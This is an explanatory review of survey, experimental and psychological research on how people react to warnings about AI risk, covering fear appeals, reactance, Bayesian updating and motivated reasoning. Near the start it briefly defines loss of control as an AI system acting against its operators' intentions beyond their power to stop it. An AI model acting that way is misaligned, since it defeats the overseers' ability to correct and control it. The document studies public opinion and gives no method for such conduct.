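# How the public and policymakers respond to evidence about AI risks

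## What counts as a response to evidence, and how it is measured

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, former employees of AI companies and executives who run those companies have publicly warned about AI. Survey researchers, political scientists and psychologists study how people respond to such warnings. Most of their methods predate AI and were developed to study nuclear power, crime policy, public finance and election campaigns. A person who hears a warning may come to think the danger is more likely, worry about it, favour a new law, or soon forget the warning. A study that measures one of these responses gives little information about the others.

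### The risks and the evidence

Pollsters and experimenters ask about very different dangers from AI. Some are present harms, such as the loss of jobs to software, or bias, where a program treats one group of applicants worse than another. Misuse means people use AI for crime or war. Loss of control means an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. Existential risk from AI is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

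One person can have several of these in mind at once. For an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, reporters interviewed a truck driver in rural Minnesota. His main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up the film *Terminator*, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). If a survey had asked him only about "AI risk", his answer would not show which of the two he meant.

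The evidence varies just as much. Some of it is expert opinion. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Readers can weigh such a statement only by how much they trust the signatories. Other evidence comes from testing a system, and readers have to judge whether it would behave the same way outside the test. Evidence can also come from incidents outside testing in which a system caused harm or nearly did. When harm was avoided, readers have to guess whether safeguards or luck prevented it.

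### Five responses

Belief is the simplest response. *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* (Gerber and Green, 1999) defines a belief as a person's assessment of how likely a factual statement is to be true, as distinct from a preference, which is what the person likes or dislikes. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology-policy group, measured a belief when they asked Americans how likely foreign governments were to attack the United States with AI within 20 years. Nearly nine in ten thought it at least somewhat likely, including 43% who thought it very likely, according to Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025).

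Worry is a feeling and may not match belief. For example, someone may expect AI to destroy many jobs but feel safe in their own. Gallup asks workers about their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% worry technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier.

Support for a policy is a preference that people can hold for many reasons. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans oppose the construction of an AI data center in their area, with 48% of all adults strongly opposed. A resident who objects to the noise or the power lines counts the same in these figures as one who fears AI.

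Many questions mix belief with preference. Gerber and Green give the example of asking which party can best manage the economy. A voter's answer depends on what he thinks the parties can do and on whether he cares more about unemployment or interest rates. When the Associated Press-NORC poll asked about the pace of AI, 64% of Americans called it too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Their answers depend on what they expect to happen and how much risk they think is worth bearing, so a change in either would change the percentages.

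Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important. It is easy to confuse with support, because pollsters also ask whether something is "important". In the same Associated Press-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults rated it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said so of protecting workers, and most said so of the environment and economic growth. When people rate each item separately, they can call all of them important. The standard measure of salience forces a choice by asking for the most important problem facing the country. The Associated Press' *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026) reports that about a third of Americans named politics and government, and about a third of the young named economic matters. WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect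 Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* draws on 10,492 people who, since 2023, have answered such a question in their own words, without a list of options. The economy and inflation came first in both parties.

The standard question has weaknesses that matter for AI. It asks about problems facing "this country today", but the most serious AI risks lie in the future and concern the whole world. Few Americans named global warming, which has the same difficulty, when asked the usual question. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) found more concern about it with a new version of the question. Replacing "problem" with "issue" does not help much. *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) found that the two wordings draw strikingly similar answers, which mostly follow how badly things seem to be going in each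 field. It concluded that an effective measure of importance "remains elusive". If more people name AI after a bad month, they may therefore think the problem has got worse without AI having become a lasting concern for them.

Action is what people go on to do, such as voting, writing to a legislator, giving money or no longer using a product. None of the polls above recorded any action. Salience is probably the best clue to whether people will act, though it doesn't show that they will. According to political scientists who write for Good Authority, people seek out more information on the issues that matter to them personally and may be more likely to vote based on them.

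The same poll can suggest a partisan split or a consensus, depending on which response the pollster picks. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans said AI is developing too fast. Yet most people in both parties agreed that human control is important.

### Polls, pre-post studies and survey experiments

A poll records what a sample of people answer at one time. Repeating it with the same wording can show that answers have changed, as with Gallup's seven-point rise, but not why. Over any year workers hear warnings, see layoffs and try new software, and a poll can't separate the effects of these. Answers also don't always reflect sincere beliefs. On questions of political fact, some respondents guess in their party's favour. The political scientist John Bullock, in Northwestern IPR's *How Does Partisanship Shape Voters' Perception of the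 Facts?*, says that when interviewers give people even slight encouragement to answer "I don't know", "the partisan gap collapses."

A pre-post study comes closer to showing cause, because it asks the same people the same questions before and after a message. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, did this at a public lecture at Harvard. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience had the last 13. Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming companies went ahead largely unimpeded. They also reported how confident they were in that estimate and whether they agreed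 with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on AI risk.

The average probability rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The argument may have caused the increase, but people may also feel some pressure to agree with a speaker after an hour with him, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, and anonymous polling only reduces that pressure. Thinking about the subject for an hour might also have changed their answers, whatever the speaker said. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered both surveys, and the rest may have reacted differently. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with a provocative title, and half of the 89 began at 40–60% or above, so the result is weak evidence of how people who would not have attended would respond. The study had no comparison group of similar people who answered both surveys but heard a lecture on something else.

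Survey experiments are one of three ways to measure responses. Researchers randomly assign respondents to read a warning, something neutral, or nothing, and then compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the text. Of the three designs, this one gives the strongest evidence about cause. Its weakness is that everyone in the treatment group receives the message, whereas most people outside a survey miss most messages.

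Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, compared the effects of reading facts in a survey with the effects of similar facts in the news. In March 2007, a random part of two national samples read that the trust fund of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for the elderly, would run out in 2018. On 23 April, the programme's trustees announced much the same thing and the press covered it. Both survey firms began surveying again within days. Reading the facts in a survey increased people's knowledge and changed their attitudes, but the announcement had no discernible effect on the public as a whole. It did affect people who were likely to have seen the coverage, though the effects were smaller than in the survey and sometimes went in the opposite direction. The findings also draw on a second comparison, about a new citizenship test.

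The delay between reading and questioning explains some of the gap between laboratory and field results. Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013) randomly assigned registered voters in one city to a laboratory or a field experiment that used newspaper material. The effects were larger in the laboratory, but the difference shrank when the delays in the two experiments were more similar. A survey experiment on an AI warning is therefore best read as measuring how the warning affects people who read it and answer immediately.

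### How many people a study needs

Two groups will differ a little by chance alone, and the difference tends to be smaller in larger studies. Suppose 300 people read a warning, 300 do not, and about half of each group favour some AI law. The standard error of the difference between the groups is √(0.25/300 + 0.25/300), or 4.1 percentage points. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error, about 8 points either way. A 5-point rise in a study of this size is therefore compatible with the warning having had no effect, or having slightly lowered support.

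Planning a study means asking the reverse question: how many people would reveal an effect of a given size? Researchers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, which they call 80% power. For an effect of 4 points the number in each group is

2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.04² = 2,450,

so about 4,900 people in all. Halving the effect to 2 points quadruples the number. With only 300 per group, a true 4-point effect would reach statistical significance about one time in six, and in those lucky cases the measured effect would have to be at least 8 points, double the truth. Small studies therefore tend to report either nothing or too much.

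Comparing how different groups of people responded takes even larger samples. If a sample divides evenly into two parties, showing that a warning moved one party 4 points more than the other takes about 9,800 people per group. Reports that some faction moved the opposite way therefore call for caution when they come from a study of ordinary size.

To get precise estimates without recruiting thousands of people, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, recommend that randomised experiments ask the question both before and after the message. If the two answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier one cuts the required sample roughly in half. Across six studies, they found that asking twice tended to give the same results as asking only afterwards, with much greater precision, although researchers had feared that people would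 stick to their first answer to be consistent.

### When unequal responses are reasonable

Suppose a large, careful experiment finds that a warning made some readers much more convinced of a risk, left some unchanged and made some less convinced. All three groups may have been rational under Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability for revising a belief on new evidence. In its odds form, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

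Three hypothetical readers, Ana, Ben and Carl, each put the chance of some AI danger at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. An insider at an AI company then warns that the danger is real. Ana thinks there was a 40% chance of such a warning if the danger is real and 10% if it is not. Her ratio is 4, so her odds become 4 to 9 and her estimate rises to about 31%. Ben thinks insiders would talk this way whether or not the danger is real, so his ratio is 1 and he stays at 10%. Carl thinks the warning is sales talk, because a company facing a real danger would keep quiet, while one promoting a product would hint that it is dangerously powerful. He puts the chance of a warning at 10% if the danger is real and 20% if it is not, so his ratio is 1/2 and his estimate falls to about 5%.

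All three have followed the rule, but they differ about the source. An experimenter who looked only at averages would see belief rise from 10% to about 15% and would miss Carl. The average would also depend on how many people like Ana the sample contained. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, make the general point that whether results from an unrepresentative sample carry over to the public depends critically on how much people differ in their response.

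Incidents can divide people in the same way. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) discusses a 1991 experiment in which supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a breakdown that engineers had safely contained. Supporters became more confident that nuclear power was safe, while opponents became more confident that it was not. As a possible explanation, Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may have expected breakdowns and looked at whether the safeguards held, while opponents may have taken any breakdown as a sign of an unsafe plant.

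How far this defence of unequal responses stretches is a matter of dispute. Bullock (2007) shows that Bayes' rule can accommodate lasting disagreement, and concludes that for this very reason it is far from an ideal standard of rationality. With a free choice of likelihood ratios, almost any reaction to a single warning will pass. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, presses a sharper objection: under the standard assumptions, differences in trust cannot make *predictable* polarisation rational, because a person's present opinion must already equal her best estimate of her future one. (Dorst himself thinks predictable polarisation can be rational, and gives up the standard assumptions to say so.)

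If a warning would raise Ana's estimate to 31%, silence from insiders must lower it to about 7%. Carl's estimate must instead rise to about 11% when insiders are silent. Someone who dismisses every warning as salesmanship but is also reassured when there are none is not following Bayes' rule, whatever he says about his sources.

Gerber and Green propose a test for bias based on a model in which a person moves only part of the way from her old estimate towards the new information. The fraction she moves is σ₀²/(σ₀² + σ₁²), where σ₀² measures her uncertainty beforehand and σ₁² measures how unreliable she thinks the source is. If the two are equal, she moves half the way. If she was much surer to begin with, and σ₀² is a quarter of σ₁², she moves a fifth of the way. People who already know a subject well should therefore move less than newcomers, even if they are not stubborn. Bias enters the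 model as a separate discount, with partisans registering only part of any unwelcome news. The test therefore compares people who were equally unsure beforehand and considered the source equally reliable. If the same evidence still moves them by different amounts, bias becomes the likelier explanation.

Few designs allow that comparison unless the researchers ask about trust before they show the message. Even then, people may distrust a source because they dislike its conclusions. That would be motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether it supports a conclusion one wants to reach. In survey results, it can look identical to Carl's response.

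## Fear appeals and reactance, from 1953

Some people dismiss a warning because they distrust its source, as Carl did. Psychologists initially thought people dismissed warnings because fear made them stop thinking about the danger. A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger to get people to take protective action. Researchers have tested fear appeals since the 1950s, mostly on health topics such as tooth decay, smoking and vaccination.

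### The dental-hygiene experiment

In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach published an experiment on 200 high-school students in Connecticut. William Allen summarised it in *Attitude and Opinion Change*. Three groups each heard a different version of a 15-minute illustrated lecture on dental hygiene, and a fourth was the control group. Every version had the same speaker, facts about tooth decay and advice. The strong version dwelt on pain, disease and damage to the body. The moderate version described these dangers more factually, and the minimal version rarely mentioned them.

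All three versions taught the facts equally well. Students who heard the strong version rated it as more interesting and of higher quality, but they also disliked it more. A week later, the minimal group reported following the advice most, while the strong group's habits had not changed significantly. The minimal group was also the most resistant to an argument the experimenters presented against the lecture. Janis and Feshbach suggested that strong fear leaves people tense if the message does not reassure them enough, and that they relieve the tension by ignoring the danger or playing it down.

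If the groups were equal, each had about 50 students. Researchers usually express a difference between two groups in standard deviations, written *d*. An experiment with 50 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between them only if *d* is at least 0.56, about twice the average effect later found for fear appeals. An experiment of this size could easily have put the three lectures in the wrong order.

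In a follow-up study, Janis and Terwilliger (1962) asked 31 adults about their smoking, then showed them a mild or a strong warning. They concluded that strong fear motivates people to develop resistance to the message, but with about 15 people per group, the study could have detected only a very large difference. Boster and Mongeau (1984), however, reported in *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages* that people followed the advice more after a frightening message in some experiments and less in others.

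### Reactance

A warning can also annoy people without frightening them. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed a theory of reactance, the anger and counter-argument people respond with when they feel a message threatens their freedom to choose. According to the handbook chapter *Freedom and Reactance to Autonomy Threat*, he assumed that people believe they are free to do certain things and are often motivated to restore a freedom when something threatens it. They may react this way even if they did not particularly want the freedom. For example, a student who rarely drinks might order a beer because a poster told him not to.

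For decades researchers inferred reactance from behaviour like the student's, which could have other causes. In 2005 James Dillard and Lijiang Shen proposed a direct measure. Participants rate the perceived threat to their freedom, meaning whether the message tried to pressure them or make a decision for them. They then rate how irritated or angry they feel and list the thoughts they had while reading, and coders count the thoughts that argue against the message. Because Dillard and Shen treated anger and counter-arguments as two parts of one reaction, the measure can count ordinary disagreement as reactance, for example when someone feels no anger but finds a flaw in a warning.

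The measure lets researchers test which wording provokes reactance. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combines 33 studies. Language that threatens freedom, such as "you must" in place of "you could", raised anger (a correlation of 0.21, or a *d* of about 0.43) and negative thoughts (0.17). Describing what people would lose by ignoring the advice, rather than what they would gain by following it, made no detectable difference. Commanding language therefore seems more likely to provoke reactance than a focus on losses.

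Angrier participants were also less persuaded, with a correlation of −0.23. If commands affected persuasion only through anger, multiplying the two correlations would put their effect on persuasion at about −0.05, which is very small. Even this may be an overestimate, because people who already disagree with a message are more likely to be angry at it.

Telling readers "You must stop using chatbots" threatens their freedom in a way that "AI could cause human extinction" does not, though they may still feel pressed to agree with the second statement. Many proposals that accompany AI warnings would restrict companies, and these ought to provoke less reactance in the general public than a ban on something people do themselves. Readers who rely on AI or dislike regulation may see such proposals differently.

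### Witte's model

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to try to explain why fear appeals sometimes work and sometimes fail. In this model, a person who meets a warning first judges how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems trivial or remote, the person pays no further attention.

If the threat seems serious, the person becomes afraid and then asks whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can do it (self-efficacy). If both answers are yes, they try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. Otherwise, they try to control the fear through denial, avoidance or reactance.

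*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a review that pools many experiments, includes two results that fit the model well. In a 2009 experiment by Wong and Cappella, a frightening message that said little about an effective remedy left people's intentions unchanged (*d* = −0.01, 277 people), while a message that stressed the remedy changed them strongly (*d* = 0.81, 278 people). *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) likewise found that behaviour changed most when a message combined strong fear with high efficacy.

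The model is hard to refute unless researchers measure efficacy, because they can otherwise explain any failed warning by supposing that the audience saw no way out. Researchers also disagree about how defensiveness affects persuasion. In the stage model in *The Impact of Vulnerability to and Severity of a Health Risk* (de Hoog, Stroebe and de Wit, 2007), defensiveness helps persuasion because a frightened person may look for faults in the warning but also has a motive to believe that the remedy works.

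### What the meta-analyses found

Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples with 27,372 participants and found that fear appeals had an average effect of *d* = 0.29, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.35. If 20% of a comparison group took a recommended step, an effect of this size would raise the figure to about 30%. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, called the effect "significant though small", according to PsyPost's *Fear based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all*. The finding contradicted the belief, held by many health campaigners by 2015, that frightening people was useless or harmful.

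The average effect of fear appeals was positive with or without a statement about efficacy, but it was twice as large with one (0.43 against 0.21). It was also 0.43 for one-time actions, such as a vaccination, and 0.21 for repeated ones, such as exercise. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Some individual samples showed the opposite of the intended effect, but most of those samples were small.

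They also tested Janis and Feshbach's original claim, using the 21 samples in which experimenters compared at least three levels of fear. Strong messages did about as well as moderate ones (*d* = −0.05), but the confidence interval runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so very strong fear could still cancel most of the benefit or add to it. The safest reading is that nobody has shown that going beyond moderate fear helps.

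Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined which kind of efficacy information matters, looking only at intentions and behavior, not attitudes. Across 158 comparisons and 19,736 participants, the average effect was *d* = 0.31. It was 0.35 when the message said that the recommended action works and 0.18 when it did not. Telling people that they were able to take the action made no difference (0.29 against 0.31), contrary to what Witte's model suggests. This result is tentative because only one study had varied the two kinds of information separately. Messages that cast doubt on the remedy still moved people in the recommended direction (0.23), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear without a remedy leads to denial.

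The two analyses are not independent, because Bigsby and Albarracín started from the earlier list of studies and reused about half of it. Some critics also think intentions are too easy to change. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), who counted only behaviour, found a small overall effect that chance could explain (*d* = 0.11, from eight comparisons).

How far these findings apply to AI is also uncertain. Four-fifths of the messages in the 2022 analysis were about health, and about half of the samples were people aged 18 to 22. A student worried about cancer can book a test, but someone worried about losing control of AI can mostly only support a policy and hope that others do too. Environmental problems are more like AI in this respect, and for those Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of just 0.06, from 11 comparisons. Tannenbaum and colleagues had found 0.24 for environmental and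 social topics, but they also counted effects on attitudes.

### Climate warnings

The best-known evidence against frightening people about climate change comes from Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). They argued that dire messages threaten people's belief that the world is just, because climate change will hurt people who don't deserve it. In one experiment, students read an article about global warming with either a dire or a hopeful ending. Those who believed strongly in a just world were more sceptical of global warming after the dire ending. In another, participants who read sentences about a just world and then watched a frightening video were more sceptical and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

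The two experiments had fewer than 150 participants in total, and the key result depends on comparing subgroups, which takes far larger samples. Neither had a group that saw no message about climate change, so they can show that a dire message did worse than a hopeful one for some people, but they are weak evidence that it did worse than no message.

In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a much larger test, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, which tried 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One intervention used gloomy facts about the effects of climate change to provoke negative emotions. It increased people's willingness to share climate information the most, by about 12 percentage points. But people who had read the gloomy facts did less than the control group on a tedious task that paid for real trees to be planted. All 11 interventions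 had small effects on belief and policy support, and the largest gain was under three points.

The larger study therefore gives little support to Feinberg and Willer's worry about disbelief. It suggests instead that fear may prompt people to talk about a danger without making them work to prevent it.

### Three articles about AI

Johanna Roniger tested the effect of emotional tone directly for her master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles, all explaining that future AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fear article described only the risks, the hope article stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope. She copied her policy questions from 2023 polls, so her results describe opinion in the first years after ChatGPT's release.

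The fear article raised the perceived level of existential risk most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of the fear article's readers chose 7, "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. The share of the fear article's readers who chose 1 was a third of the control group's. Readers found the fear article less credible, which somewhat reduced its effect.

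All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among readers of the hope article, apparently because they had more faith that regulation would work, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant. The fear article increased support the most for a six-month pause in some AI development. The fear and hope articles also slightly increased readers' intentions to read or talk about the subject.

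With about 300 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.23 between any two groups, or about 11 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. The rise from 2% to 9% is far larger than chance would usually produce in groups of this size. The comparison between the hope and fear articles on regulation is much less certain. In Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, messages had an effect 0.17 larger when they presented the remedy as effective than when they did not mention its effectiveness. Roniger's experiment had only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Her failure to find a significant difference is therefore no evidence that tone doesn't matter for regulation.

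It is also unclear how much of the difference is due to tone. Roniger wrote the articles herself and says they differed in other ways too. She tried to isolate emotion by asking readers what they had felt. But she could not assign feelings at random, so people who were already worried about AI may have both felt more fear and wanted more regulation, whichever article they read. She adds that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and that it is hard to draw solid recommendations from this study alone.

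She also did not measure reactance. She asked about emotions such as fear and hope, but not whether readers felt pressured or argued against the article. Kestin and Soares, who surveyed the audience of the Harvard lecture, did not measure it either. Readers may have found the fear article less credible because of reactance, or because they reasonably distrusted one-sided writing.

### Extinction and thoughts of death

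Unlike most health messages, warnings about human extinction tell readers that everyone might die. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that this makes such warnings ineffective. They write as advocates who want to mobilise the public for stricter AI policy, and existential risk was the weakest theme in their own message test.

Trippenbach and colleagues base their argument on terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, reminders of death cause deep anxiety, and people protect themselves by defending their self-esteem and clinging to their existing worldview. They infer from this that most people will dismiss a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" once its boldness has caught their attention. In support, they cite the lack of mass mobilisation after three years of prominent warnings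 and the very low number of internet searches for "AI extinction".

That evidence fits several explanations equally well. Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that people underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. People may also find extinction unlikely or be tired of hearing about it. To isolate the effect of fear of death, an experimenter would have to compare two warnings that differ only in whether they mention dying.

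Health research comes close to that comparison. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared fear appeals that used the word "death" with those that did not, and rejected the predictions they had drawn from terror management theory. Messages that used the word moved people in the intended direction both on the same day (*d* = 0.16) and more than two weeks later (*d* = 0.35).

Their figures still give Trippenbach and colleagues some support. Same-day effects were about twice as large for messages that did not mention death (0.34) as for those that did. The difference of 0.18 has a standard error of about 0.08, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though the messages also differed in topic and audience. When a message mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, such as tanning, the average effect was slightly negative (−0.11), but it was based on only 18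 samples and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The theory has a mixed record. Researchers testing it typically ask people to write about their own death and then judge someone who praises or criticises their country. Burke, Martens and Faucher combined 277 experiments in 2010 and found a fairly large average effect, a correlation of 0.35, but unpublished failures could have inflated that average. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Richard Klein and colleagues repeated a well-known 1994 experiment in 17 laboratories, with 1,550 participants in the analysis. They could not reproduce the effect, even in laboratories that the original researchers had advised. Supporters of the theory objected to how the project chose which data to exclude. One failed replication does not refute the theory, but the theory is a poor basis for claims about how most of the public will react to AI warnings.

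Readers and listeners in the AI studies did not, on average, dismiss what they were told. Roniger's fear article raised the perceived risk of extinction. The Harvard audience also raised its estimates after hearing a co-author of the book the slogan comes from. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one of several stories about harm from AI. Every story increased concern.

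These studies are better evidence on belief and worry than on mobilisation, the outcome Trippenbach and colleagues care about. Roniger came closest to measuring it when she asked about reading and talking, but she recorded only what people said they intended to do over the next six months.

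## Motivated reasoning, from 1979

People can reject a warning because they would rather it were false, even if they don't feel frightened or pressured. They may not notice that they have held it to a higher standard than they apply to good news. Psychologists have studied this kind of motivated reasoning since the 1970s, and critics have replied for just as long that people who only want the truth would often behave the same way.

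### The death-penalty experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, gave 48 Stanford students mixed evidence on whether the death penalty deters crime. Half of the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each read about two studies invented by the experimenters, one that found a deterrent effect and one that did not. One study compared crime over time and the other compared different places, and the experimenters varied which method went with which result.

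The students rated how convincing each study was on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave an average of 1.4 to the study that found deterrence and −1.8 to the other. Opponents gave the same studies −2.1 and 0.1. After reading both, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

Students first saw a card with only a study's result, and both groups said their views had moved toward that result. The groups diverged only after reading about the study's method and the criticisms of it, which gave them material for arguments.

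The experimenters asked students how much their views had changed instead of comparing their answers before and after. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found the same biased ratings in further studies, and people again said they had become more extreme, but direct before-and-after measures did not show this. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence sometimes makes people more extreme, but not often. When researchers repeated the 1979 experiment online in 2014, they got the same ratings and self-reports. But when they randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence, people moved towards the evidence they had read. It is therefore well established that people give higher ratings to studies that support their views, but much less certain that mixed evidence drives people further apart.

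### Wanting to be accurate and wanting an answer

Many psychologists once assumed that people believe what they want to believe. In the 1970s, critics pointed out that they could explain every supposed case without mentioning wishes. For example, a student who attributes a good mark to talent may be flattering herself, or she may have done well before and be drawing the obvious conclusion.

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, tried to settle the argument by describing how a wish could affect a conclusion. She distinguished between accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, and directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. In the experiments she reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, but only if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would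 have to justify themselves. This suggests that the goal affects how people take in information, not just what they say afterwards.

According to Kunda, people with a directional goal search their memory for facts and rules that support the answer they want, but they accept that answer only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. For example, someone who hopes to do well at university may recall her past successes and forget her failures, then feel that she has weighed the evidence fairly. Strong evidence can still force people to accept things they dislike. If Kunda is right, wishes should matter most where the evidence is weak or ambiguous enough to support several answers.

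Bias may also arise because people often fail to think of possibilities that conflict with what they already believe, a simpler explanation that Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed in *Considering the opposite*. Telling participants to be fair did not remove their bias. It worked better to ask them whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite. This suggests that some people wanted to be fair but lacked a method.

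### Seeking and disputing evidence

*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports two experiments on gun control and affirmative action, with 262 students in total. Taber and Lodge told the students that they would have to explain the issue to others and should therefore be even-handed.

In one task, students could open 8 of 16 hidden arguments, each labelled with the organisation that had supplied it, such as the National Rifle Association, which opposes gun control. The most politically knowledgeable third of students chose arguments from their own side 70–75% of the time. In another task, students had to read four arguments for each side. Knowledgeable students and those with strong opinions spent 25–50% longer on the arguments they disagreed with. Taber and Lodge also asked the students for their thoughts, and most thoughts about opposing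 arguments were attacks. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) had already found that people read unwelcome arguments for longer and judged them weaker.

Taber and Lodge also measured attitudes directly, with six questions before and after each task. They fitted a line that predicted each student's later position from the earlier one. A slope of 1 means people stayed where they were, and a higher slope means supporters became more supportive and opponents more opposed. Among the most knowledgeable students who rated arguments about affirmative action, the slope was 1.27. Students who knew little about politics mostly did not become more extreme.

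Each of these slopes came from only about 40 students. Taber and Lodge's study also had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without reading any arguments, so it cannot rule out Kuhn and Lao's suggestion that simply thinking about a subject can move people's opinions.

### Numeracy and the gun-ban table

If knowledgeable people are better at defending their opinions, education might make disagreement worse. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, tested this by giving 1,111 American adults a table of invented results. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. The cream appears to do harm, since 75% of the patients who used it improved, compared with 84% of the others. Many people see the 223 and conclude that the cream works.

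Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about whether cities that banned carrying concealed handguns had less crime. The researchers swapped the column headings for half the participants, so each table could support either conclusion.

Overall, 59% of participants got the answer wrong. Among roughly the most numerate tenth, 75% read the skin-cream table correctly, but only 57% did so for the gun table. Greater numeracy helped liberal Democrats mainly when the table showed that the ban reduced crime, and conservative Republicans mainly when it showed the reverse. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people checked the arithmetic only when the obvious answer was unwelcome. On their account, people were protecting their standing in a political group, since one citizen's opinion about guns has almost no effect on crime but can lose him friends if his group disagrees with it.

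The evidence that numeracy widened the gap was fairly thin. About 110 people were in the top tenth for numeracy, or around 14 from each political side for each version of the table. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the whole sample, but the term testing whether numeracy helped the two sides differently in the two gun tables had a *z* of 2.17, just over the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance.

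Later results have been mixed. Ballarini and Sloman reported failing to replicate the effect, though a 2017 guest post for Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, questioned whether their replication was convincing. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021), a larger test with the analysis fixed in advance, did not reproduce the original result either. In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues used a table about immigration policy. Participants did worse when the correct answer went against their values, but the most numerate were no more polarised than the rest.

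Some of the wrong answers may not be sincere. Khanna and Sood (2018) offered some participants a small payment for accuracy after they had seen the table, and found that part of the apparent bias came from people who understood the data but gave the answer they preferred. The claim that people read politically charged data less accurately when they dislike the answer has held up better than the claim that numeracy makes this worse.

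### The same pattern without a motive

Druckman and McGrath (2018) argue in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* that almost none of the usual evidence for motivated reasoning shows a motive. People who care only about accuracy may still respond differently to the same message because they trust different sources, as Ana, Ben and Carl did.

Druckman and McGrath discuss an experiment in which a statement about the scientific consensus persuaded most groups that humans are causing climate change, but not Republicans who knew a lot about politics. These Republicans may have resisted an unwelcome conclusion, or they may have had little confidence in climate scientists. A listener can even have good reason to do the reverse of what a speaker recommends, if the listener thinks the speaker is well informed but has opposite goals.

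The objection applies to most of the founding experiments. A student who opened the NRA's arguments may have thought the NRA was more reliable, and a careful reader should spend longer on a surprising argument. Taber and Lodge accepted that one could reasonably replace "bias" with "skepticism" throughout their article, since people may have thought hard about the opinions they defend.

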